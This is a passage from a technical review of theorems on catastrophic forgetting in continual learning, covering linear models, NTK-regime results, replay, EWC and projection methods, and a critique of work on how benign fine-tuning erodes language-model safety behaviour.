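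The lookup table in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* gives an exact case of this reduction in a large language model. The text determines which rows the model reads, and training changes only the rows that the new task's text uses. If the model reads no changed row for an old input, including all the text before the position in question, every activation and output score stays exactly the same.

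This guarantee holds for any behaviour, and checking it only requires comparing two lists of rows. The seven tasks together changed about 0.2% of the table. But each task shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with earlier ones, including those for the standard chat formatting in every example. Old-task inputs therefore failed the condition, and their last activations drifted by 26% to 62%.

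## What do existing theorems about forgetting assume?

The bounds above limit forgetting for a given amount of drift, but they don't predict how much drift training will cause. Other theorems assume a specific form for the data, the model and the training procedure, which lets them predict how much the model will forget. Their conclusions and what counts as a feature both depend heavily on these assumptions.

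### Linear regression on a sequence of tasks

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies one of the simplest learners that can forget, a linear model with output $w^\top x$. Each task leaves some directions of $w$ undetermined, so many values of $w$ fit it perfectly. The paper assumes that at least one value, $w^*$, fits every task perfectly. The model trains on one task until its loss is zero, then moves to the next without access to earlier data.

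Gradient descent ends at the nearest weights that fit the new task, so each stage of training is a projection:

$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*).$$

The matrix $P_t$ removes the part of the error that lies in the span of task $t$'s inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. Forgetting occurs because removing error along the new inputs can bring back error along the old ones.

Suppose task A has the single input $(1, 0)$ and task B the single input $(\cos\omega, \sin\omega)$, and the right answers come from $w^* = (0.6, 0.8)$. Starting from zero, training on A gives $w = (0.6, 0)$, which outputs the correct 0.6. If the angle $\omega$ is 45°, the right answer for B is about 0.99, but the model outputs 0.42. Training on B moves the weights along B's input to $(1.0, 0.4)$. B is now correct, but the output for A is 1.0, so its squared error has risen from 0 to 0.16. After $n$ passes through both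 tasks, the general formula is

$$F_A = 0.64\,\sin^2\omega\,(\cos^2\omega)^{2n-1}.$$

| Angle between inputs | Forgetting after one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 45° | 0.160 | less than 0.000001 |
| 80° | 0.019 | practically 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

After one pass, two tasks interfere most when the angle between them is intermediate. After many passes, the pairs that interfere most are nearly aligned, because each pass corrects so little of the remaining error. When tasks have many inputs, several principal angles describe how their directions line up. Evron and colleagues prove that learning two tasks once each causes no forgetting, whatever their labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°.

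Forgetting can be far worse over longer sequences. If the model sees each task once, an adversary can choose tasks so that the average loss on them approaches 1, the highest value the assumptions allow. The adversary keeps consecutive tasks similar, so the weights barely approach $w^*$, and places most tasks almost at right angles to the final task. This can't happen if $T \geq 3$ tasks recur in a fixed cycle, because forgetting after $k$ stages is then at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ once $k$ exceeds $T^2$. With ten tasks and a million stages, the bound is 0.1.

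The features in this model are the input coordinates, which training cannot alter, so even near-maximal forgetting comes entirely from changes to the readout $w$.

### Very wide networks

Under suitable conditions, a very wide neural network also behaves like a linear model during training. Its output is approximately

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \psi(x)^\top (w - w_0), \qquad \psi(x) = \nabla_w f(x; w_0),$$

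where $w_0$ is the random starting point. The vector $\psi(x)$ has one entry per weight, giving the effect of a small change in that weight on the output for $x$. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, or the lazy regime, because the weights move so little that $\psi(x)$ stays constant.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, use this to calculate forgetting. Training on task B moves the weights only along the gradient vectors of B's examples. It can therefore change an old output only if the old example's gradient vector overlaps with those directions. For one later task, their bound amounts to

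$$\sum_{x \in A} \big(f_B(x) - f_A(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; \sigma_A^2\,\cos^2\omega\;\|w_B - w_A\|^2,$$

where $\sigma_A$ is the largest factor by which A's gradient vectors magnify a weight change, and $\omega$ is the smallest principal angle between the tasks. For several later tasks, the published version adds up one such term per task. That step is not valid in general: two updates that each raise an output by 1 raise it by 2 together, so the squared change is 4, not 2. Multiplying the sum by the number of later tasks repairs the bound.

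Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting gets worse as tasks become more aligned. Evron and colleagues disagree and attribute that conclusion to a loose upper bound. In the two-input example, however, the bound is exact. At 45° the weights moved by $(0.4, 0.4)$, which has squared length 0.32, and half of that is 0.16, the amount forgotten. When the tasks in this example are nearly aligned, the model forgets little because after learning A it already almost fits B, so the weights hardly move. This requires the tasks to share a solution. If B required a different answer for the same input, alignment would be perfect and the model would lose the old answer completely.

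In the same regime, orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) provably prevents forgetting on stored examples. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) analyses this method, which stores the gradient vectors of old examples and removes from each update any component along them. For a stored example $x$, this means $\psi(x)^\top \Delta w = 0$, so its output cannot change. In the example above, OGD would store A's gradient, $(1, 0)$, so only the second weight could change. Fitting B at 45° would then move the weights from $(0.6, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is $w^*$, and A's output would stay at 0.6.

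The theorem assumes that the gradient vectors stay constant, and it covers every old training example only if memory is unlimited. Bennani and colleagues tested OGD on a sequence of tasks with increasingly rotated digits, using a network with about two weights per training example. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 17.8 percentage points on average. When they recomputed the stored gradients after every task, the drop was 8.6 points, so outdated gradients caused about half of the original drop. On an image benchmark with 1,166 weights per example, recomputing made almost no difference, as the theory predicts for such a large network. But accuracy still fell by 13 points with either method, so constant gradients on stored examples are not enough to protect a whole task.

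The features in these theorems are the gradient vectors $\psi(x)$, not the activation patterns that an SAE decomposes. The proofs also assume that these features never change. Doan and colleagues say that an important next step is a theory that allows the features to change.

### Clusters with orthogonal centres

In *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026) work out how many neurons and examples a small network needs to learn a sequence of tasks. In each task, the data form four noisy clusters. The positive class has centres at $\mu_+$ and $-\mu_+$, and the negative class at $\mu_-$ and $-\mu_-$, so no straight line separates the classes. The vectors $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are at right angles to each other and to those of every other task. The network has fixed output weights and one layer of $m$ hidden neurons, each of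 which squares its input. It learns $K$ tasks in turn from $n$ examples each, with no replay, taking $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ per task.

Their proof tracks the effect that each later task $j$ leaves on the network, which depends mainly on the matrix

$$A_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i x_i^\top.$$

Apart from an error that shrinks as the network gets wider, the size of the change in training loss on an old task is $\eta T$ times the size of the average of $x^\top \big(\sum_j A_j\big)\, x$ over the old examples. With unlimited data, the noise in the two classes would cancel and leave $A_j = \tfrac12(\mu_+\mu_+^\top - \mu_-\mu_-^\top)$. This matrix has no effect at the old centres, because they are at right angles to the new ones. For task $k$ in $d$ dimensions, the theorem bounds what remains:

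$$|F_k| = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\eta T\sqrt{K-k}}{d\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\eta T\sqrt{K-k}}{d^2\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)} + \frac{\eta^2T^2K^2}{\sqrt m}\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The first term comes from finite samples and the last from finite width. The middle term comes from noise in old examples that lies along new centres, and neither more data nor more neurons will reduce it. All three terms vanish as $d$ grows if $\eta T$ is about $d^2$, $n$ about $d^2K$ and $m$ about $d^8K^4$. A separate argument extends the result to fresh examples.

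With 100 dimensions and three tasks, the requirement of $d^8K^4$ neurons comes to about $8 \times 10^{17}$. Taheri and colleagues saw the predicted trends in networks with 10,000 neurons or fewer, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover networks of that size.

The first term implies, surprisingly, that more data for *later* tasks should reduce forgetting of earlier ones. In a test on handwritten digits, a network learned to distinguish zeros from ones, using 50 examples, and then twos from threes. Training on more twos and threes generally reduced forgetting of the first task, averaged over 15 repetitions.

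The cluster centres are the natural features here, but they are properties of the data rather than the network. Taheri and colleagues analyse only the lazy regime, where the hidden layer hardly changes, and leave networks that learn new features as an open problem. In the lazy regime, a uniform penalty for moving away from the previous weights only acts like a smaller step size, so it does not fundamentally improve the bound.

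### Replay with planted features

Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, do follow a network as it learns features. An input for task $m$ has two parts. The first is $\alpha_m\, y\, v_m$, where $y$ is the label (+1 or −1), $v_m$ is a fixed feature vector of length 1 and $\alpha_m$ is its strength. The second is Gaussian noise that is independent of the label and at right angles to every task's feature. (The covariance formula in the paper achieves this only when the features are at right angles to each other, so correlated features need a slightly different definition.)

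The network has $R$ hidden neurons. Each multiplies both parts of the input by its weights $w_r$, cubes the results and adds them. While learning task $m$, the network trains on all the data from tasks 1 to $m$. The theorem shows that it can still forget earlier tasks.

The proof tracks $w_r^\top v_k$, which measures how well neuron $r$ has learned task $k$'s feature, and $w_r^\top \xi$, which measures how well it has memorised the noise $\xi$ in a particular training example. Cubing amplifies whichever is already larger. If memorised noise wins, the network can fit its training examples while classifying new ones little better than chance. The outcome depends on the cumulative signal for task $k$,

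$$S_{m,k} = \frac{\sum_{p=1}^{m}\alpha_p^3\,(v_p^\top v_k)}{(\sigma\sqrt d)^3},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\sigma\sqrt d$ the typical length of the noise vector. Related tasks can therefore strengthen an old feature. If task $k$ has strength 1, it contributes 1 to the numerator. A later task of strength 2 contributes 2.4 if its feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the old one, but only 0.08 if the correlation is 0.01.

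Ding and colleagues prove results for two starting points. If the network fails to learn task $k$ at first, it may continue to fail, or later tasks may add enough signal for it to succeed. If it does learn task $k$, it may either retain it or fall back almost to guessing. The conditions for the second case are, leaving out constants and a further lower limit in the first line,

$$\text{forgetting:}\quad S_{m,k} \lesssim \frac{\alpha_k R^{1/3}}{n},$$

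$$\text{retention:}\quad S_{m,k} \gtrsim \frac{\alpha_k R^{1/3}\sigma_0}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{m} + \frac{nm}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the size of the random initial weights, which the theorem requires to be tiny when $d$ is large. The limit for retention is then far below the limit for forgetting, so the same sequence of tasks can satisfy both conditions. This need not be a contradiction, because the theorem shows only that each outcome occurs at some training time. But a developer couldn't use these conditions alone to tell which outcome to expect.

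In a simulation with three weak, nearly orthogonal features and 100 examples per task, the network learned the first task and then forgot it, even with full replay. Raising the correlation between features to 0.3 or 0.7 reduced the forgetting.

That seems to contradict the other results, in which orthogonal tasks don't interfere. The best case in Masip and colleagues' feature-reader theorem was also when tasks shared no features. The results differ largely because they assume different amounts of data. Taheri and colleagues assume about $d^2K$ examples per task, enough for the noise to average out. Ding and colleagues allow only a number that grows like a power of $\log d$, so the network can easily memorise noise, and an unrelated task does nothing to reinforce the old feature. Whether unrelated tasks are safe therefore depends on an assumption about sample size, which is separate from the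 features.

### Why perfect continual learning is hard

All of these theorems restrict the tasks. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) consider what a learner would need to handle a much wider range in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*. The developer can choose any pass-or-fail test of performance, and each task then has a set of weight settings that pass. An optimal learner must always choose weights that pass on every task so far, for every sequence of tasks in the permitted family.

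Such a learner must remember more than the setting it is using. Suppose settings $a$, $b$ and $c$ pass the first task and $d$ fails, and the learner is using $a$. If only $c$ and $d$ pass the next task, the learner has to choose $c$, so it must have kept enough information to know that $c$ passed the first task and $d$ didn't. Settings that pass exactly the same tasks form a group. When the family of tasks is rich enough, the learner must be able to reconstruct at least one setting from every group that has passed all the tasks so far. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory, and use it to explain why methods that store old examples tend to be more reliable than methods that only penalise weight changes.

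The result about computing time has a similar basis. Finding weights that pass all the tasks is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. For some families of sets, this decision is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

However, the paper gives a doubtful example when it claims that the problem is already NP-hard for linear models that must keep every error below a fixed limit. But the acceptable weights for each task then satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and linear programming can efficiently decide whether two such lists have a common solution. The paper's extension to neural networks is doubtful too, because it assumes that their sets of acceptable weights are at least as hard to intersect as these. The proof also covers tropical hypersurfaces, a more complicated family that this objection doesn't affect.

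Even where it holds, the theorem rules out only an efficient learner that succeeds on every sequence in a rich family. A guarantee for a narrower family is still possible, as the linear-regression results show. Knoblauch and colleagues also leave open whether efficient approximate methods could have guarantees. The theorem also doesn't prevent a developer from certifying a particular update, or from guaranteeing an old behaviour without requiring success on the new task.

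### The assumptions compared

| Theorem | Data | Architecture | Training | Old data kept | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues | Any tasks with a shared exact solution | Linear model | To zero loss on each task | None | Given: the input coordinates |
| Doan and colleagues | Any | Very wide network | Lazy regime, plain gradient descent | None | Given: gradient vectors, fixed at the start |
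| Bennani and colleagues | Any | Very wide network | Lazy regime, updates at right angles to stored gradients | A gradient vector for every protected example | Given: gradient vectors, fixed at the start |
| Taheri and colleagues | Noisy clusters with orthogonal centres | One hidden layer, squared activations | Lazy regime, limited number of steps | None | Given in the data: cluster centres |
| Ding and colleagues | One feature vector per task, plus noise | One hidden layer, cubed activations | Feature learning with full replay | All of it | Given in the data, then learned by the network |
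| Knoblauch and colleagues | Any sequence from a rich family | Any | Any | Enough for perfect memory | None |

None of these theorems starts from a feature that someone discovered by examining a trained network.

### Planted features and SAE features

In the replay theorem, the feature $v_k$ is a fixed vector in input space that the researchers build into the data before training begins. The sign of the input's component along it gives the right answer. An SAE feature is a direction in a trained model's activations, so it is a different object from $v_k$ even in Ding and colleagues' small network.

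Suppose two hidden neurons have $w_1^\top v = 2$ and $w_2^\top v = 1$. Without noise, an input equal to $v$ produces the activations $(8, 1)$ and the output 9. If later training swaps the two values, the same input produces $(1, 8)$ and the output is still 9. The planted feature cannot have changed, because it is part of the data, but the activation direction that represents it has turned by about 76 degrees. An SAE trained on the old model would show a large drift in a feature that the network has fully retained.

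An SAE can also fail to distinguish planted features. Suppose the two neurons have weights $w_1 = 2u$ and $w_2 = u$ for some vector $u$. Any planted feature that activates them then produces activations along the line through the origin and $(8, 1)$. However well it is trained, an SAE would find only one feature across two tasks with different planted features.

To apply a retention theorem of this kind to an SAE feature in a language model, researchers would have to establish several things:

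- **The data model fits the text.** Some identifiable part of each input would have to determine the behaviour, with the rest acting like independent noise. What makes a request dangerous depends on how its words combine, so it may not correspond to any fixed vector in the input.
- **The SAE finds the right direction.** The trained model would have to represent the planted feature along a recoverable direction, and the SAE would have to find it to within a known error, whatever random values its own training started from.
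- **The match survives further training.** The theorem follows the alignment between weights and a vector in the data, whereas an SAE follows activations, and the example above shows how these can come apart.
- **Training works as the theorem describes.** The replay proof uses a single hidden layer and cubed activations. Language models have many layers, attention and more complicated training methods.

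Researchers could sensibly begin with networks trained on planted features, because they could compare an SAE's directions with those features before and after each task. In a language model, a causal experiment could help with the second requirement by showing that its output depends on the direction the SAE found. But the experiment could not supply the signal strengths, correlations and noise level in the replay theorem, because those are properties of the training data.

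## Why can protecting a fixed set of directions fail as training goes on?

Even without a theorem about the training data, a developer can measure which weight changes would damage an old behaviour, then steer later training away from them. Many methods do this with the same approximation, which is accurate only near the weights where the developer measured.

### The cost of a small weight change

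Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to input $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a weight change $\Delta\theta$ moves the model's answers on old-task inputs:

$$D(\Delta\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $\Delta\theta = 0$ and never negative, so it has a minimum there and its expansion has no linear term. Its second derivatives at that point form the Fisher information matrix,

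$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big],$$

which measures how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the model's output distribution. (This $F$ is a matrix, unlike the forgetting $F_A$ of earlier sections.) Therefore

$$D(\Delta\theta) = \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta + O(\|\Delta\theta\|^3).$$

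If the old model's probabilities exactly match the old task's data, $D$ is also the rise in loss on that task. Otherwise, the same formula approximates forgetting near a minimum of the old loss if $F$ is replaced by the Hessian of that loss (its matrix of second derivatives).

If a model has two weights, and $F$ has 100 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then changing the weights by $a$ and $b$ raises the loss by about $50a^2$. Changing the first weight by 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5, while changing the second appears to have no effect.

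### Penalties and projections

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds this estimated cost to the new task's loss. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it as

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{c}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2,$$

where $c$ sets how much the old task counts. They treat what the model learned from task A as a probability distribution over weights, approximate it by a Gaussian centred on $\theta_A$, and use that as the starting assumption for task B. The penalty works like a spring on each weight, stiffer for weights that matter more. EWC reduces forgetting on several benchmarks, but its penalty is an estimate of the damage and does not bound it.

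*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the penalty with the full Fisher matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights. EWC usually keeps only the diagonal, so it ignores how changes to different weights combine. If 1,000 weights push the output the same way, changing them together can raise the loss on the earlier task by 1,000 times as much as the diagonal predicts.

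Even the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix is easy to compute incorrectly. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports that popular code libraries square the combined gradient of a batch instead of squaring each example's gradient. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, the combined gradient is zero and the weight looks unimportant, although it affects both examples.

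Projection methods altogether forbid weight changes that would raise the loss on earlier tasks. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Global continual learning*, derive the best update when the quadratic approximation is accurate, every earlier task ended at a minimum and nothing has been forgotten so far. This update minimises the new loss subject to $\Delta\theta^\top \bar H\,\Delta\theta = 0$, where $\bar H$ is the average Hessian of the old tasks, so the weights may move only in directions where the old losses are flat. They show that orthogonal gradient descent implements this rule.

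To compare the methods on the two-weight model, suppose the new task's loss is

$$L_B = \tfrac12 a^2 + \tfrac12 b^2 + \tfrac12 ab - b + \tfrac23.$$

EWC's solution follows from the update formula in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), $\Delta\theta = -(H_B + cD_A)^{-1}\nabla L_B$, where $H_B$ is the new task's Hessian and $D_A$ is the diagonal of $F$. With $c = 1$, the results are:

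| Method | Final $(a, b)$ | Estimated cost to old task | Loss on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.667 |
| No protection | (−0.667, 1.333) | 22.2 | 0 |
| EWC | (−0.005, 1.002) | 0.001 | 0.164 |
| Projection at every step | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.167 |

At the starting point, the gradient of $L_B$ is $(0, -1)$, so the first training step does not change the sensitive weight $a$. A developer who checked only that step might conclude that training on B needed no protection. But the term $\tfrac12 ab$ changes the gradient as soon as $b$ moves, and unprotected training eventually leads to a cost of 22.2.

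### Exact and approximate protection

One kind of projection needs no approximation. Cosentino (2026), in *PLATE*, considers weight changes $\Delta W$ that satisfy

$$\Delta W\,h(x) = 0$$

at every layer and for every old input $x$, where $h(x)$ is the activation that the layer receives from the old model. Such changes cause no forgetting. The first layer's output stays the same, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the network. This holds for changes of any size, so a fixed set of protected directions can last through unlimited training.

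However, the developer needs to know the activations of every possible old input. If those activations span all of a layer's dimensions, the layer cannot change at all. Cosentino's method works without old data, so it uses repeated patterns in the trained weights to estimate which directions to protect. It also allows some updates that affect old outputs.

Let $r$ be the largest root-mean-square change in old outputs, to first order, that a weight change of length 1 in the permitted directions can cause. Under assumptions about the loss's curvature, Cosentino shows that the worst permitted change of small length $s$ causes forgetting between $k r^2 s^2$ and $\tfrac{\beta}{2} r^2 s^2$, apart from cubic terms. The constants $k$ and $\beta$ depend on the loss. So whenever $r$ is above zero, some permitted update causes forgetting, though training might not make that update.

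### Drift caused by curvature

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain why fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a model's safety behaviour. They argue that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss steers training into the directions that safety behaviour is sensitive to. Random weight changes would be very unlikely to weaken safety, because in a model with a billion weights, on average only a ten-millionth of a random update's squared length lies within any given set of 100 directions.

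They measure a behaviour by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses, and assume that the original model is already optimal. The loss of behaviour, $\Delta u$, then equals the KL divergence above. The sensitive subspace $M$ consists of the $d$ directions in which $F$ is largest, and the matrix $P$ extracts the part of a vector that lies in $M$. With $g$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights and $\nabla g$ for its Hessian there, the argument needs three conditions:

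- Low rank: $F$ has $d$ eigenvalues of at least $\lambda$, and all the others add up to at most $\varepsilon$.
- Initial orthogonality: $\|P g\| \le \varepsilon$, so the first step almost misses the sensitive subspace.
- Curvature coupling: $\|F^{1/2} P\,\nabla g\, g\| \ge \gamma$, so the gradient turns towards that subspace as the weights move.

Springer and colleagues treat training as a continuous path with velocity $-g$. Differentiating once more gives an acceleration of $\nabla g\, g$, so after time $t$

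$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g + O(t^3).$$

In the two-weight model, $g = (0, -1)$ and $\nabla g\, g = (-\tfrac12, -1)$. The sensitive weight therefore moves by about $-\tfrac14 t^2$, even though its gradient is zero at the start. Here $\lambda = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\gamma = \sqrt{100} \times \tfrac12 = 5$.

One of their theorems bounds the damage from entering the sensitive subspace, and another bounds how fast training enters it:

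$$\Delta u \ge \tfrac12\,\|F^{1/2}P\,\Delta\theta\|^2 - O(\|\Delta\theta\|^3),$$

$$\|F^{1/2}P\,(\theta(t)-\theta(0))\| \ge \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3).$$

(In the appendix's proof, the $\varepsilon t$ term is also multiplied by the square root of $F$'s largest eigenvalue.) Combining the two, Springer and colleagues conclude that the loss of behaviour grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$ early in training. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which would explain why safety can seem to collapse suddenly.

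### Problems with the fourth-power law

The combination doesn't work as stated. Even with $\varepsilon = 0$, the leading part of the bound is $\gamma^2 t^4/8$. But the weights move a distance roughly proportional to $t$, so the remainder in the damage theorem can be as large as $Ct^3$ for some constant $C$, which is larger than any fixed multiple of $t^4$ when $t$ is small enough. With $C = \gamma = 1$ and $t = 0.1$, the bound is $0.0000125 - 0.001$, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. The bound becomes positive only once $t$ exceeds $8C/\gamma^2$, and by then the expansions may no longer be accurate. In the version of 18 February 2026, the paper's appendices relax other assumptions but keep the cubic remainder, so they don't solve this problem.

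The factor $\lambda$ doesn't follow from the definition of $\gamma$ either, because that definition includes $F^{1/2}$ and so already accounts for how sensitive the behaviour is. In the two-weight model, $\gamma^2t^4/8$ is $3.125t^4$, which matches $50a^2$ when $a = -\tfrac14t^2$. Multiplying by $\lambda$ would make the result 100 times too large. The proof in the appendix also gives $\gamma^2t^4$ without $\lambda$.

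A small change to the example shows that the missing step can make the conclusion false. Suppose the old behaviour depends on the weights through

$$q = a + \tfrac14 b^2,$$

and the true loss of behaviour is $50q^2$. (This is the KL divergence for a model that outputs $q$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.) At the starting weights, $F$ is the same as before, so all three conditions hold with the same values. But fine-tuning moves $a$ by about $-\tfrac14t^2$ and $b$ by about $t$, so their effects on $q$ nearly cancel. The loss then grows like $0.35\,t^6$, which for small $t$ is far below any multiple of $t^4$. Training does enter the sensitive direction, but the path along which the behaviour stays the same curves that way too.

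In an appendix, Springer and colleagues let the sensitive subspace rotate during training but require the rotation to be weak compared with $\gamma$. That requirement would exclude this example, but their main result doesn't include it. A correct fourth-power law may well exist under such a condition, though it would need a new treatment of the cubic term.

Even a repaired theorem would apply only when curvature coupling is present. Without the $\tfrac12ab$ term in the new task's loss, $a$ would never move and the original two-weight model would not degrade. Springer and colleagues' theorems don't establish how many fine-tuning tasks have strong coupling, though their paper describes fragile alignment as an intrinsic property of gradient descent.

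The drift theorem describes training without protection, so it does not support the paper's claim that projecting updates away from the sensitive subspace $M$ offers only temporary safety. If a method removes the component in $M$ from every update, the weights never move within $M$, however strong the coupling is. To show that such a method fails, one has to show that the sensitive directions themselves change.

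### When the sensitive direction turns

Protection fails for the behaviour that depends on $q$. Projection at every step keeps $a$ at 0 while $b$ moves to 1. The quadratic approximation predicts no damage, but $q$ has risen to $\tfrac14$, so the true loss is 3.1. Unprotected training ends with a loss of 2.5, so in this case protecting the original direction is slightly worse than not protecting it.

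Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar problem in a trained network. They added noise to the weights of an agent that had learned to play a single Atari game. Noise in directions that were completely irrelevant according to the Fisher matrix should have had no effect, but it harmed the score as much as noise scaled to change less important weights more. Both did less harm than uniform noise. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. Lanzillotta and colleagues state more generally that methods that approximate an old loss around its solution work only if later solutions stay nearby. When they moved the solutions further apart, such methods performed poorly.

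A developer could measure the sensitive directions again as training proceeds. For the behaviour that depends on $q$, the sensitive direction is $(1, b/2)$, which turns as $b$ grows. Suppose the developer re-estimates it each time $b$ has moved by $h$, and lets the weights move only at right angles to the latest estimate. When $b$ reaches 1, the loss is about $3.1h^2$. This is 0.03 with ten estimates and 0.0003 with a hundred, compared with 3.1 for a single estimate at the start.

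Springer and colleagues concede that their warning does not apply if the projections are continuously updated. Updating also has some experimental support, since recomputing stored gradients after each task roughly halved forgetting in one of Bennani and colleagues' tests of orthogonal gradient descent.

But re-estimating the directions requires old-task inputs, and doing it often could take a lot of compute for a large model. Each new estimate also protects the current behaviour, including any damage already done. In the example, every interval between estimates adds $h^2/4$ to $q$, and later estimates never reverse that increase. To get a guarantee from re-estimation, the developer would need a proved limit on how fast the sensitive directions can turn between estimates, or a bound that covers every weight setting in a region.

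### Measuring overlap in language models

Springer and colleagues tested parts of their account by fine-tuning two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Another model rated the models' responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is most harmful. Their "seemingly benign" group contains risky financial advice, bad medical advice, and 100 general instructions selected because training on them tends to weaken safety.

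| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Benign (three datasets) | 2.07–3.63 | 2.15–3.42 | 1.10–1.31 | 1.38–1.77 |
| Seemingly benign (three datasets) | 3.15–3.94 | 3.68–3.86 | 1.18–4.71 | 3.65–3.82 |
| Openly harmful (one dataset) | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning often made the models more harmful in the paper's tests, but not always. The paper reports that every kind of fine-tuning had this effect, yet with LoRA the Llama model's score fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.10, whether it was trained on dialogue summaries or mathematics problems.

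To test whether the geometry explained the pattern, Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from 100 safe responses, after randomly compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, as the low-rank condition requires. Some of this drop was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. The rapid fall among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence that the condition holds.

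Springer and colleagues then calculated an overlap score, $\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, for the compressed weight changes. This is the same quadratic approximation as before, apart from a factor of one half. With full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for the harmful dataset and the two bad-advice datasets than for the benign ones. It did not distinguish the selected general instructions from the benign datasets, although training on those instructions raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relationship with harmfulness. They suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make overlap with the old Fisher matrix less informative.

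These results support the idea that movement in sensitive directions accompanies a loss of safety, but the experiments didn't test how the movement came about. They didn't measure curvature coupling, which Springer and colleagues consider too computationally demanding to measure, or check whether damage grew with the fourth power of time. The overlap score, which the paper presents as a way to assess risk in advance, can be calculated only after fine-tuning because it requires the final weight change.

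The paper's theory offers one link between weights and the activation directions that interpretability researchers study. In a layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, if all the error signals for a behaviour lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace of the outputs, the Fisher matrix estimated from examples of that behaviour has rank at most $rd$. With $d = 4{,}096$, one output direction can correspond to up to 4,096 sensitive directions among the nearly 17 million in weight space. Protecting one feature may therefore mean constraining thousands of combinations of weights.

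### Does safety have its own subspace?

Protecting a subspace is most useful if safety depends on it and other learning doesn't. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They compared each model's weights before and after alignment training and took the strongest directions of change as candidates. They also tried candidates from training on safe responses alone.

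In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned aligned models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. For Qwen-2.5 3B, this raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 61% to 73% and the harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping only the part of the update in the strongest half of the alignment directions gave an accuracy of 65% and a harmfulness score of 1.69, compared with 64% and 1.62 for the same number of alignment directions chosen at random. The strongest directions thus contributed more than random ones to both useful and harmful learning. Removing the strongest directions instead reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones, but reduced mathematical ability faster.

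They also compared the main directions of different updates. In the aligned models, useful and harmful updates overlapped most with each other. In models trained specifically for safety, the safety update overlapped more with the useful update than with the harmful one. This is not what we would expect if alignment and harmful training changed the same safety-related directions in opposite ways. Activations showed a similar lack of separation. Across 5,000 prompts per dataset, harmful prompts sometimes shared more of their main directions with mathematics problems than with other harmful prompts.

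These tests compare whole subspaces, so they could miss a single distinctive direction. Two groups of activations can fill the same 100-dimensional subspace and still have different averages along one line within it. The study therefore doesn't rule out a causal feature for refusal, but it makes it less likely that a developer can protect safety by blocking a few dominant directions without also blocking useful learning. Freezing components identified as safety-critical has not reliably preserved safety either.

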